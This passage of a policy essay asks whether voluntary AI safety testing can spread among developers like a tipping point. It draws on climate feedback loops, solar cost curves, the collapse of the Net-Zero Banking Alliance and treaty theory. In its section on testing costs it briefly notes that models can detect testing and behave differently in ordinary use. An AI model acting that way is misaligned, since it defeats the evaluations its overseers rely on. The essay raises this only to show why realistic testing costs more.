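In the unravelling example, a change like this by the most committed company would lead all the others to follow. That has not happened. Six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI paused some of its own training, so at least one major rival did not take the change as permission to stop holding back. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic changed only its promises. It kept testing and maintained its existing safeguards, so rivals that cared about its conduct had little to react to.

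### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, a few months after Anthropic decided that it couldn't promise to pause alone, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

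The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. They said competitive pressure keeps companies from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In a threshold model, this means that no actor has a threshold of zero.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Research by Andreoni and colleagues offers some support for this. Polling preferences helped most of their experimental societies of students to change, but those students all stood to gain from the switch. If AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma instead, knowing that everyone would like a slowdown won't produce one.

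Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace of AI by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, but the other two require partners. Within hours, Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed embedded evaluators, and the biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace.

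These endorsements are weak evidence about the companies' thresholds. A company might endorse a joint slowdown because it would slow down if its rivals did, or because it expects no such agreement and wants to look responsible. Neither OpenAI nor Musk's company has since gone as far as Anthropic in letting evaluators in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively, and for governments to support them by changing their incentives and helping to monitor them. The paper leaves OpenAI's specific proposals on pace for later.

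In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. A law would remove the threshold problem, since companies would no longer have to guess what their rivals would do.

Amodei also still believes in a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would be a form of peer influence that a single pioneer could start. But he names no practice that spread this way, and becoming interested in a practice is easier than adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,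 likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. His larger objection is that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

### What the companies have done alone

The companies' actions have been less conditional on rivals' behavior than their promises are. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold while it gathered evidence about the safety of its models. OpenAI didn't make either step conditional on what other developers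 did.

An earlier promise may have helped bring about OpenAI's pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that this was the first time it had paused any development over safety. OpenAI said that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though the break-in had made them more urgent. If the promise did help, a written commitment had some effect on a company under intense competitive pressure, which is the kind of effect Anthropic's critics feared losing.

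*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. A rival that skips it could do the same training with about a sixth less computing power.

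Anthropic's clearest act of restraint came after it dropped its promise to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He also says that no incident prompted the delay, and he doesn't make it conditional on other developers delaying too.

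He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay could use up nearly half of its lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because a company can do other research while it waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

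Both companies therefore have a threshold of zero for a delay of a few weeks. Their thresholds may be higher for a longer delay. We don't know whether either would wait six months while a rival released a better model, and the competitor clauses suggest that neither would promise to. Rivals would also find it hard to copy Amodei's delay with confidence, because outsiders can't see when a company starts a training run. They have to rely on what Anthropic or the METR team in its offices tells them.

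OpenAI's next framework should provide better evidence. The company said in August that it was rewriting its current framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the models OpenAI was building. OpenAI was still applying the current version in September and appears not to have published a replacement by early December. If the new version keeps the duty to pause at the Critical level, Anthropic's retreat will look like an isolated case. If it makes that duty depend on what rivals do, two of the three earliest adopters will have replaced a promise to stop on their own with a promise to stop only if rivals do too.

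## Feedback loops in the climate and in clean energy, and whether testing has one

Once a system passes a tipping point, its own feedback carries it to a different stable state and keeps it there. A developer that would stop testing as soon as governments and rivals stopped pushing has not passed one. Ice provides some of the clearest examples of tipping points because climate scientists can say what the feedback is and roughly how strong it is, while few claims about companies are that specific.

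### How melting ice causes more melting

Ice reflects much of the sunlight that reaches it, while open water absorbs most of it. When some ice melts, the exposed water absorbs more heat, the area warms, and more ice melts. A warmer surface also radiates more heat to space, which counteracts the warming. *Global Stability Properties of the Climate* (2019) explains the Earth's possible climates as the result of competition between these two feedbacks.

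Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), measure the strength of a feedback by its loop gain, g. This is the further change that one unit of change produces after going once around the loop:

Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t)

If g is 0.5, one degree of warming causes another half a degree, then a quarter, and so on, and the total approaches two degrees. When g is between 0 and 1, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original change. If g is 1 or more, the additions never shrink, and the change continues after its original cause has stopped.

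Abrams and colleagues cite observations that one degree of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and that this loss warms the region by another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. If that is one trip around the loop, g is between 0.3 and 0.5. The loop then turns one degree of warming into 1.4 to 2 degrees and stops, so it is too weak to cause tipping. This fits what Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) report in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. Summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, but they no longer generally regard it as one, because the ice shrinks in proportion to the warming influence on it.

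Loop gain also appears in the threshold models. In Granovetter's model it is the slope of the curve F, which has to exceed 1 for adoption to run away. In Manski's formula it is β, the strength of peer influence. When β is 0.5, copying doubles the effect of a law, but adoption falls back if legislators repeal the law. Evidence that developers influence each other is therefore not enough to show that testing can tip.

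### Why the ice may not come back

A small invented example shows what happens when the loop is strong enough. Suppose that ice covers a region and that losing all of it would warm the region by 4 degrees. Let u be the temperature the region would have under full ice cover, and x the share of the ice that has gone. The actual temperature is

T = u + 4x

Ice melts while T is above zero and grows back while T is below zero. At first u is −3 and no ice has melted, so T is −3. Then an outside push raises u to 1, and the ice begins to melt.

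If the push ends when half the ice has gone, u returns to −3, T drops to −1, and the ice grows back. If the push ends when 80 percent has gone, T is −3 + 3.2, or 0.2 degrees, which is still above freezing, so the rest melts without any push. The point of no return is 75 percent, where T is zero, and it plays the same role as the critical mass in Granovetter's model.

Once all the ice has gone, the region stays at 1 degree even though u is back at −3. The ice returns only if u falls below −4.

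| u | Outcome if the region starts with full ice | Outcome if it starts with no ice |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Ice, at −5 degrees | Ice, at −5 degrees |
| −3 | Ice, at −3 degrees | No ice, at 1 degree |
| −1 | Ice, at −1 degree | No ice, at 3 degrees |
| 1 | No ice, at 5 degrees | No ice, at 5 degrees |

In the two middle rows, the outcome depends on the region's history. This is called hysteresis, which means that a system does not return to its old state when the original push is removed.

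According to Lucarini and Bódai (2016), in *Edge States in the Climate System*, today's sunlight could support either the present warm climate or a "snowball" Earth covered in ice, and geological evidence suggests that the Earth did freeze over more than 540 million years ago. In the simple model in *Entropy production and multiple equilibria* (2011), the warm climate disappears when sunlight falls to about 98 percent of its present level, and the frozen one disappears when it rises to about 108 percent. A 3 percent drop in sunlight would therefore freeze this model planet, and restoring the lost sunlight wouldn't thaw it.

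West Antarctica is a more pressing case, with a different loop. Much of its ice rests on ground that slopes downward inland, so as the edge of the ice sheet retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that about 2 degrees of warming above pre-industrial temperatures commits West Antarctica to partial collapse. In the simulations, the ice doesn't regrow to its modern extent until temperatures are at least 1 degree below pre-industrial levels. The team found these thresholds with an experiment that nobody can run on an industry. It changed the temperature by only 0.0001 degrees a year so that the ice could keep up, Garbe explains on the blog of the European Geosciences Union (EGU).

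### From neighbourhoods to the climate and back

The term "tipping point" began in social science. Kopp and colleagues trace it to work by Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling on white residents leaving American neighbourhoods once enough black families had moved in. Later evidence has called that account of neighbourhood change into question. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* popularised the term in 2000, and climate scientists adopted it a few years later, partly to convey urgency. In 2007 Timothy Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber applied it to society again, arguing that climate policy should tip the economy towards low emissions before the climate tipped.

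In *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050*, Otto, Donges and colleagues (2020) surveyed experts, held a workshop and reviewed the literature to find out which parts of society could tip in this way. The survey produced twelve groups of candidates, from energy production to education and moral norms. The experts also rated, from 1 to 6, how confident they were that each would tip and contribute substantially to ending carbon emissions by 2050. No candidate averaged more than 4 ("rather confident"). Energy production and storage averaged 3.8, and values and norms averaged 3.

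Most of the experts didn't put a number on the threshold. Many also named interventions, such as ending a subsidy, instead of systems, even though the survey included a written definition of the systems it covered. The results are therefore more useful as a list of ideas than as evidence that these systems have tipping points. The proposed threshold for energy, at least, is measurable, because it is the price at which clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuels.

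The two Global Tipping Points reports developed the idea further. The 2023 report applied the theory of complex contagion to social norms, while the 2025 report deals mostly with technology. Its section on beneficial changes, *Positive tipping points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025), draws on Lenton and others (2022) to distinguish several feedback loops. People copy and learn from each other, production gets better and cheaper with practice and scale, and complementary products appear, as charging stations did for electric cars. Only the first of these loops is social contagion, and a technology can spread through the others even if nobody cares what their neighbours do.

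### Solar power

Solar power is the best-documented case of a cost loop. As factories make more panels, panels get cheaper, more people buy them, and factories make still more. Engineers often use Wright's law to describe how cost falls with production. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. With a learning rate of 20 percent, three doublings reduce the cost to 51 percent of its starting level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

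The actual rate has been higher. ITRPV (2026), a technology roadmap from the solar industry, puts it at 26 percent for the period from 1976 to 2025, so three doublings leave 41 percent of the original price. Cumulative shipments grew from 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2003 to 3,178 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is ten doublings in 22 years. At 26 percent per doubling, that reduces the price by about 95 percent.

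The loop also requires buyers to respond to the lower price. With a learning rate of 26 percent, the price falls by about 0.43 percent for every 1 percent increase in cumulative production. For sales to keep growing at a steady rate through this loop alone, every 1 percent fall in price would have to raise annual sales by about 2.3 percent. If buyers respond less than that, sales still grow, but their growth rate declines.

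Showing that low prices drove the adoption of solar panels is harder than showing that adoption lowered prices. Otto and colleagues credit tariffs, subsidies and mandates with starting the growth that then lowered costs, so low prices don't explain early adoption. Since then, solar has become competitive on price in many places. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants was $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, and $35 in India, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. PV Tech reports elsewhere that solar generation grew by 30 percent in 2025 and had grown tenfold in ten years. The cost loop predicts this pattern, but prices and sales affect each other, so, as in Manski's reflection problem, the two curves can't show how much each drove the other.

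ITRPV measures prices rather than costs, and overcapacity caused part of the steep price fall in 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2025, annual factory capacity was about twice that year's shipments. Prices rose by about 9 percent during 2025 after China regulated its market, and shipments barely grew. GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* reports that annual installations were expected to fall in 2026 for the first time in over two decades.

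Alkemade and colleagues say that solar power has already passed a tipping point worldwide. A year with fewer installations wouldn't refute this, because existing panels would keep working and total capacity would still grow. But China installed 65 percent of the capacity added in 2024, so one government's decisions can still greatly change the global figures. The claim that solar no longer needs any outside support is less certain than the cost feedback loop, which is well established.

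### What could make testing cheaper or more valuable

Safety testing has a loop like this only if one company's testing makes testing cheaper or more valuable for the next. AI models already do some of the red-teaming, and they will probably make it cheaper as they improve. But that fall in cost would happen even if no rival tested, so it is a common cause and doesn't produce a cascade.

Shared test suites are the most promising candidate for a feedback loop in testing. The Institute for Progress estimated the American testing institute's annual costs at $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. If developers' costs divide in the same way, nearly two-thirds of their spending is on things they could share. Six companies with these same costs that split the shareable part equally would each pay $17.8 million a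 year instead of $38.3 million. This cut of slightly more than half is about as much as costs would fall over three doublings of cumulative output at a 20 percent learning rate.

Most of the saving comes early, however. When a second company joins, the first one's bill falls by $12.3 million. When a sixth joins, each of the other five saves only another $0.8 million. Shared tools are a good reason for two or three companies to start together, but they add little to the pressure on the last company to join.

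A growing supply of evaluators could also help. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and what they learn at one company should make them quicker at the next, as far as confidentiality allows. Until organisations train more evaluators, though, each company that hires a team may make it harder for the next to find one. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have six people each, so providing a team of that size to each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 36 experienced people. Testers told Axios in 2026 that they were already struggling to keep up.

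Testing could become more valuable if customers and insurers came to expect test reports. Otto and colleagues considered a similar loop, in which products carry information about their greenhouse gas emissions. The experts thought it might tip once most products did so, but they gave it an average confidence of only 3, "rather uncertain". The leading AI developers already publish reports on most of their major models. But there seem to be no published figures on whether customers pay more for a well-tested model or insurers charge less to cover one. Without such a reward, cheaper tests would lack the second half of the solar loop, in which a lower price attracts more buyers.

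Feedback loops can also be political. Alkemade and colleagues mention that electric cars created an industry that lobbies for electric cars. If evaluation becomes a large business, evaluators will have a reason to lobby for compulsory testing. Accenture, one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, may become an effective lobbyist, though perhaps for the kind of testing it sells.

### What makes testing harder

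Costs fall quickly for products that factories can make in large numbers, such as solar panels and batteries. Alkemade and colleagues contrast these with complex, customised projects such as nuclear power plants and building renovations, where costs fall more slowly. A set of multiple-choice biology questions is more like a mass-produced product, since a computer can run it on any model, while an expert's attack on a new model's safeguards is more like a customised project.

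The number of models is also small. METR listed twelve evaluations done in partnership with developers over three and a half years. Solar power doubled ten times after 2003, and ten doublings from twelve would mean more than 12,000 evaluations.

Meanwhile, tests have to improve as models do. Suppose the industry tests ten models a year, and the cost of a test falls by 20 percent each time the total number of models tested doubles. Between the end of the first year and the end of the eighth, the total grows from 10 models to 80. These three doublings would reduce the cost of a test to 51 percent of its original level. But if better models also make testing 10 percent more expensive each year, seven years of increases multiply the cost by 1.95, which returns it to roughly where it started.

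There is good reason to expect such increases, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic now do so well on quick biology tests that the results are largely inconclusive. Developers therefore have to replace their cheapest tests with the kind whose costs fall slowly.

Models can also detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in ordinary use, so testers have to make their scenarios more realistic, which takes more work. Sharing tests makes them cheaper, but it also makes this problem worse. When many companies use the same test suite, its questions are more likely to leak into training data, which may shorten the suite's useful life. Google piloted sealed evaluations to keep test questions secret, and these could weaken the feedback loop if developers used them for their most capable models.

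A shorter test is an improvement only if it finds as much as the longer one did, so the shorter time that outside testers now sometimes get is not by itself evidence of a learning curve.

The last loop comes from competition. The more rivals delay their models for testing, the more sales a company can win by releasing early. This incentive is part of f, the gain from free riding in the earlier payoff formula. It grows as testing spreads and works against further spread, much as a warmer surface radiates more heat to space, which works against further warming.

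### Whether testing would outlast a subsidy

We can use the same formula to check whether testing has hysteresis. In the earlier example, a company gained 2 from testing regardless of what its rivals did (b), paid 3 for it (c), lost 4 in sales if no rival tested (s), and gained up to 4 from conforming (d). Suppose a government pays all six developers to test and later stops paying.

If nobody is testing, a company starts only when its cost falls below b − s, which is −2. The government therefore has to pay it more than 5. Once everyone is testing, a company continues as long as its cost is below b + d − f.

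| Gain from free riding (f) | Companies start if the cost is below | Companies continue if the cost is below | When the subsidy ends and the cost returns to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6 | All continue |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | All continue |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | All stop |

In the first two rows, testing behaves like the ice, because a temporary push changes it permanently. In the third, the government has to keep paying for testing to continue. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest finding out whether testing would last before paying for a push of this kind. A large subsidy that gets every developer to test would show very little about whether they would continue after it ended.

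Rising costs can undo a change that seemed permanent. In the second row, companies keep testing after the subsidy ends because testing still leaves each of them better off by 1. If harder tests raise the cost from 3 to more than 4, an increase of more than a third, each company does better by stopping even if all its rivals continue. Adoption among developers could therefore tip and later tip back without any change in the law or in beliefs about safety. The melting of an ice sheet can't be undone in this way, because ice doesn't become more difficult to melt from one year to the next.

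Some of the costs of testing are start-up costs, such as hiring a team and building secure systems for outsiders. A company that has already paid them saves less by stopping. This would widen the gap between the cost at which companies start testing and the cost at which they stop, but probably not enough to offset a large gain from free riding.

### Which criticisms apply to AI

Climate researchers have argued for years about how far the comparison between ice and society should go. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (2018), found 23 features in published definitions of tipping points and no clear pattern by discipline. Milkoreit later warned against overusing the term in *Social tipping points everywhere?* If any fast change counts as tipping, policymakers can no longer infer from the term whether the change will continue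 without support. The same applies to AI, where the sudden rise in published safety frameworks in February 2025 could be mistaken for tipping, although most of the companies were meeting a deadline.

A related criticism is that researchers tend to look only for loops that promote change. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (Eker, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 36 articles and found that most relied on narrative evidence, studied a single system and left out the loops that resist change. Campaigns against fossil fuels can spread a norm but also provoke polarisation and resistance from industry. The criticism applies fully to the race to the top, whose supporters describe how customers, recruits and regulators reward testing but say less about tests that become less useful over time or rivals that release early. Resistance can also explain why one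 case is a poor guide to another. Alkemade and colleagues say that Norway's car market tipped towards electric cars around 2012, but Norway has no car manufacturers, so the change presumably met less opposition than it would have in Germany. In AI, the companies that would bear the cost of testing are among the most powerful in the world.

Kopp and colleagues object to the term even for the climate, arguing that it implies a single threshold where there may be none. In some simulations of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, the same path of emissions only sometimes leads to a collapse. Vu and Wettlaufer (2026), in *Stochastic Snowball States in Planetary Climate*, found something similar when they added random variation to a model planet's orbit. On fairly elongated orbits, the ice disappeared over a range of starlight levels instead of at one level, and some planets might never settle into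 a stable state. Chance should matter even more with six developers, since a new chief executive or a single accident could change the outcome.

They also object that people mistake policy targets for facts of nature. Negotiators chose 1.5 degrees of warming as a goal, but many people now speak of it as the point where the climate tips. It is easy to make the same mistake with capability thresholds. OpenAI's warning line on its virology test is 31 percent, but nothing in particular happens in the world when a model's score rises from 30 percent to 32.

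Some of the objections matter less for AI. Kopp and colleagues worry that talk of climate tipping points makes the public fatalistic. In the experiment they cite, however, people who read about tipping points felt no less able to control climate change than people who read about gradual warming. For AI testing, the greater risk is probably complacency, because a legislator who expects testing to spread by itself has less reason to require it.

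Abrams and colleagues, including Milkoreit, defend the term "tipping point" but define it more strictly. It must have a self-amplifying feedback strong enough to sustain itself, a threshold, and a new state that persists. They conclude that smartphones did not tip, because adoption had feedback loops and lock-in but no sharp threshold. They also argue that a threshold is rarely one number. Whether electric cars take off depends on price, charging stations, fuel costs and other factors, so an improvement in one can make up for a weakness in another. Similarly, in the payoff formula, the number of rivals that must be testing before a company will test too depends on the cost of tests and the gain from free riding.

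But they don't apply the definition consistently. They infer that electric cars have a threshold from the S-shaped curve of adoption, but many products have such a curve without tipping. They also rate thresholds as weaker in social systems than in the climate or in ecosystems, because people can see a threshold coming and act to move it. AI developers can do this more easily than most groups, since a few executives can quickly agree on a rule.

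Kopp and colleagues want researchers to describe abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately, and to look for "leverage points" where a small intervention has a large effect. Separating these properties would also improve claims about AI. If someone says that the adoption of embedded evaluators is about to tip, readers could ask whether the third company will find them easier to accept than the second did, and whether the first two would keep them if the White House lost interest.

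## What climate pledges and treaties suggest about agreements among AI developers

A voluntary pledge can collapse when Washington turns against it, as the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did after members left. The alliance started in April 2021 with 43 banks and backing from the UN Environment Programme. Members had to target net-zero emissions by 2050 and align their financing with limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

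The Net-Zero Banking Alliance grew quickly. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) puts its peak at nearly 150 members, and Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) says they held more than 40 percent of global banking assets. The alliance began to shrink a month after Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, which suggests that adoption by a quarter or a third of a group is not enough to make a practice last.

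| Date | Banks that left |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase |
| Later in January 2025 | Canada's largest banks |
| March 2025 | Several large Japanese banks |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS |

The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within 32 days of one another, before Trump took office. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the alliance gave members more flexibility in its guidance in April 2025, but large banks kept leaving. On 27 August the steering group called a vote on the alliance's future (UNEP FI, 2025), and the alliance closed on 3 October. Banks can still use its guidance individually.

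### Whether the banks copied each other

In an unravelling, each departure leaves the group too small for the next member to stay. If American politics instead caused all the departures, the banks most exposed to it should have left first, regardless of what the others did.

The American banks seem to have left mostly for political reasons. All six had to deal with Republican officials, and some US lawmakers were alleging that membership broke antitrust rules, as Insurance Journal (2025) notes. ESG Dive (2025) reports that a parallel alliance of asset managers suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025. That October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). Both alliances unravelled in January, which suggests that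 their troubles were related. Copying may still have sped up the exits, since no bank would have wanted to be the last big American member left for politicians to attack.

The summer exits fit unravelling better. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. In effect, Barclays was stating its threshold, although it also had a large American business and may have had political reasons it preferred not to give.

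Most members had not left the banks' climate alliance when it closed. A vote ended the shared pledge even for banks that might have kept it. This can't happen in a threshold model, where each actor decides for itself. An agreement among AI developers could also be ended by a vote, even for developers that might have kept to it.

The alliance also had no way to penalize banks for leaving. Several of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, so leaving may not have changed their practices.

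### Treaties that enforce themselves

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many members a treaty can have when nobody can force countries to obey it. Such a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are six countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 7, but if all six cut, each nets 8. Suppose also that treaty members always do what is best for the members as a group. With four members, each gains 12 from the cuts and pays 10. If one left, the other three would gain only 9 each from their own cuts, so they would stop cutting, and the country that left would lose its profit of 2. No member therefore leaves, but a fifth country won't join, because it gets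 12 for free as an outsider and would net only 5 as a member.

If each cut is worth 6 instead of 3, the treaty shrinks from four members to two. Two members are now enough to make cuts worthwhile, so a third could leave knowing that the others would keep cutting. The four-member treaty achieved two-thirds of the possible gain, and the two-member treaty achieves a third. Barrett found that treaties of this kind tend to achieve least, relative to what is possible, when there is most to gain from cooperating.

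The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did far better. Barrett's later work attributes much of this success to a trade restriction. Members stopped trading these chemicals, and products that contained them such as refrigerators, with countries outside the treaty. Outsiders lost little while membership was small, but each new member enlarged the market closed to them and made joining more attractive. The same property produced tipping in the airline security model. The protocol also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being one of a handful of members. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

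The trade restriction wasn't the only reason the Montreal Protocol worked. The United States had good reason to act even alone because it expected to prevent so many skin cancers, substitutes were fairly cheap, and from 1990 rich members paid much of poorer members' compliance costs. An agreement on AI testing couldn't rely on any of these conditions.

William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a similar penalty in *Climate Clubs*. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, no agreement to make large emissions cuts was stable without a penalty. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in most regions. At $100 a ton, the tariff worked much less well because joining cost more than paying it.

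A penalty like this could change the worst case in the earlier payoff example, where a developer would skip the tests even if all five rivals ran them. Suppose a developer that doesn't test loses customers worth 4 when all its rivals belong to a club, and proportionately less when fewer do. Its threshold falls from 1.25, which is impossible to meet, to 0.625, which means it would test if four of its five rivals did, so four companies would still have to start together.

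### Knowing where the danger point is

Countries might also cooperate without penalties if they knew exactly how much pollution would cause a disaster. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Students in groups of ten announced how much they intended to pay towards a common target, then decided how much to actually pay. If the group missed the target, everyone lost a large sum. When the target was exactly 150 units, most groups reached it. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, groups almost always failed, and players tended to pay less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

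Suppose each player loses 15 if the disaster happens and gives up 1 for each unit of effort they contribute. If the group is one unit short of a known target, a player who contributes that unit avoids losing 15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, an extra unit within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth 0.15 to the player who contributes it and 1.5 to the group of ten. The group gains from the extra unit, but the player who contributes it gives up more than they get back, so each player would rather someone else did it.

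With these numbers, paying becomes worthwhile for the individual again once the range is narrower than 15 units. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found such a dividing line experimentally in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide.

AI developers seem to be well on the wrong side of this line, because they disagree about where to set their capability thresholds and often can't tell whether a model has crossed one. The experiments suggest that research into where the danger begins, such as laboratory trials with novices, would do more for cooperation than research into how bad a disaster would be. But the students in the experiments weren't competing for customers, so knowing where the danger begins might help companies less than it helped the students.

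AI may also have no single point at which it changes from safe to dangerous. In the essay *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner doubts that anyone can pinpoint one. The essay also describes a drawback of drawing a false line. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 degrees of warming, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. An invented line might help AI developers reach an agreement, but it would give them an excuse to abandon the agreement as soon as a model crossed the line and nothing happened.

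### What could replace the trade restriction

The Montreal Protocol's trade restriction had two useful features: countries could escape it by joining the protocol, and it cost outsiders more as membership grew. Nothing in place for AI in 2026 clearly has both features.

| Possible penalty | Does it exist in 2026? | Does it reach Chinese developers? | Does it reach open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
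| Loss of the EU market | Yes, in law | If they offer models there | Partly, since copies stay in use |
| Loss of government contracts | Apparently no general testing rule | Some bans, for other reasons | Only if rules cover contractors |
| Loss of insurance | In a small way | Through their customers | Through businesses that use them |
| Loss of chips or cloud computing | Chip controls, but not tied to testing | Yes, but testing doesn't lift them | Not once people have downloaded them |

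The European market is the closest equivalent. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based, and the most capable open-weight models don't get the exemptions given to smaller ones. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger threat than anything in the voluntary code of practice. But the European market doesn't grow as more developers test, so each new tester adds nothing to the pressure on the rest. A Chinese developer that earns its money at home would lose little by staying out of Europe. If its model is open-weight, Europeans who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

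Governments could refuse to buy from developers that don't let outsiders test their models. The United States appears to have no general rule of this kind. Several governments have barred DeepSeek's chatbot from official devices over data security, so DeepSeek couldn't get the bans lifted by testing for dangerous capabilities. A purchasing rule would apply to open-weight models only if it covered what contractors run on their own computers.

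Insurance is less developed but perhaps more promising. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and a few sell separate cover for systems that pass an audit. Most of this concerns companies that use AI and does little about a catastrophe that a developer might cause. But insurers can influence how a model is used even when no Western regulator can reach its developer, because a German manufacturer that runs a Chinese open-weight model still wants to be insured. The pressure could also grow as more developers publish comparable test results, because an insurer has more reason to suspect a developer that stays silent when five out of six have published than when only one has.

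Access to chips is the strongest incentive, and the hardest to use in this way. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes Dario Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate chip access, export controls and safety standards. The coalition would resemble a climate club, but it has only been proposed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but this gives Chinese developers no reason to test their models, because testing would not get the restrictions lifted.

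A club modeled on the Montreal Protocol would offer chips in exchange for inspected safety testing. American officials would probably refuse to offer China this deal, since one purpose of the chip export controls is to slow Chinese AI down. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives a reason not to rule China out permanently. China refused binding climate targets for years and now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels.

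Cloud companies could refuse to run untested models. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the largest, also develop AI, so a joint refusal could look like an attempt to shut out competitors.

### Antitrust limits on joint action

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Accusing the climate alliances of breaking this law worked even without a court ruling against them, because a bank could end its own legal risk by leaving. AI developers now face a similar accusation.

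On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to hold back improvements to their products (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Prices didn't rise, but the plaintiffs say subscribers will get less for the same money. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

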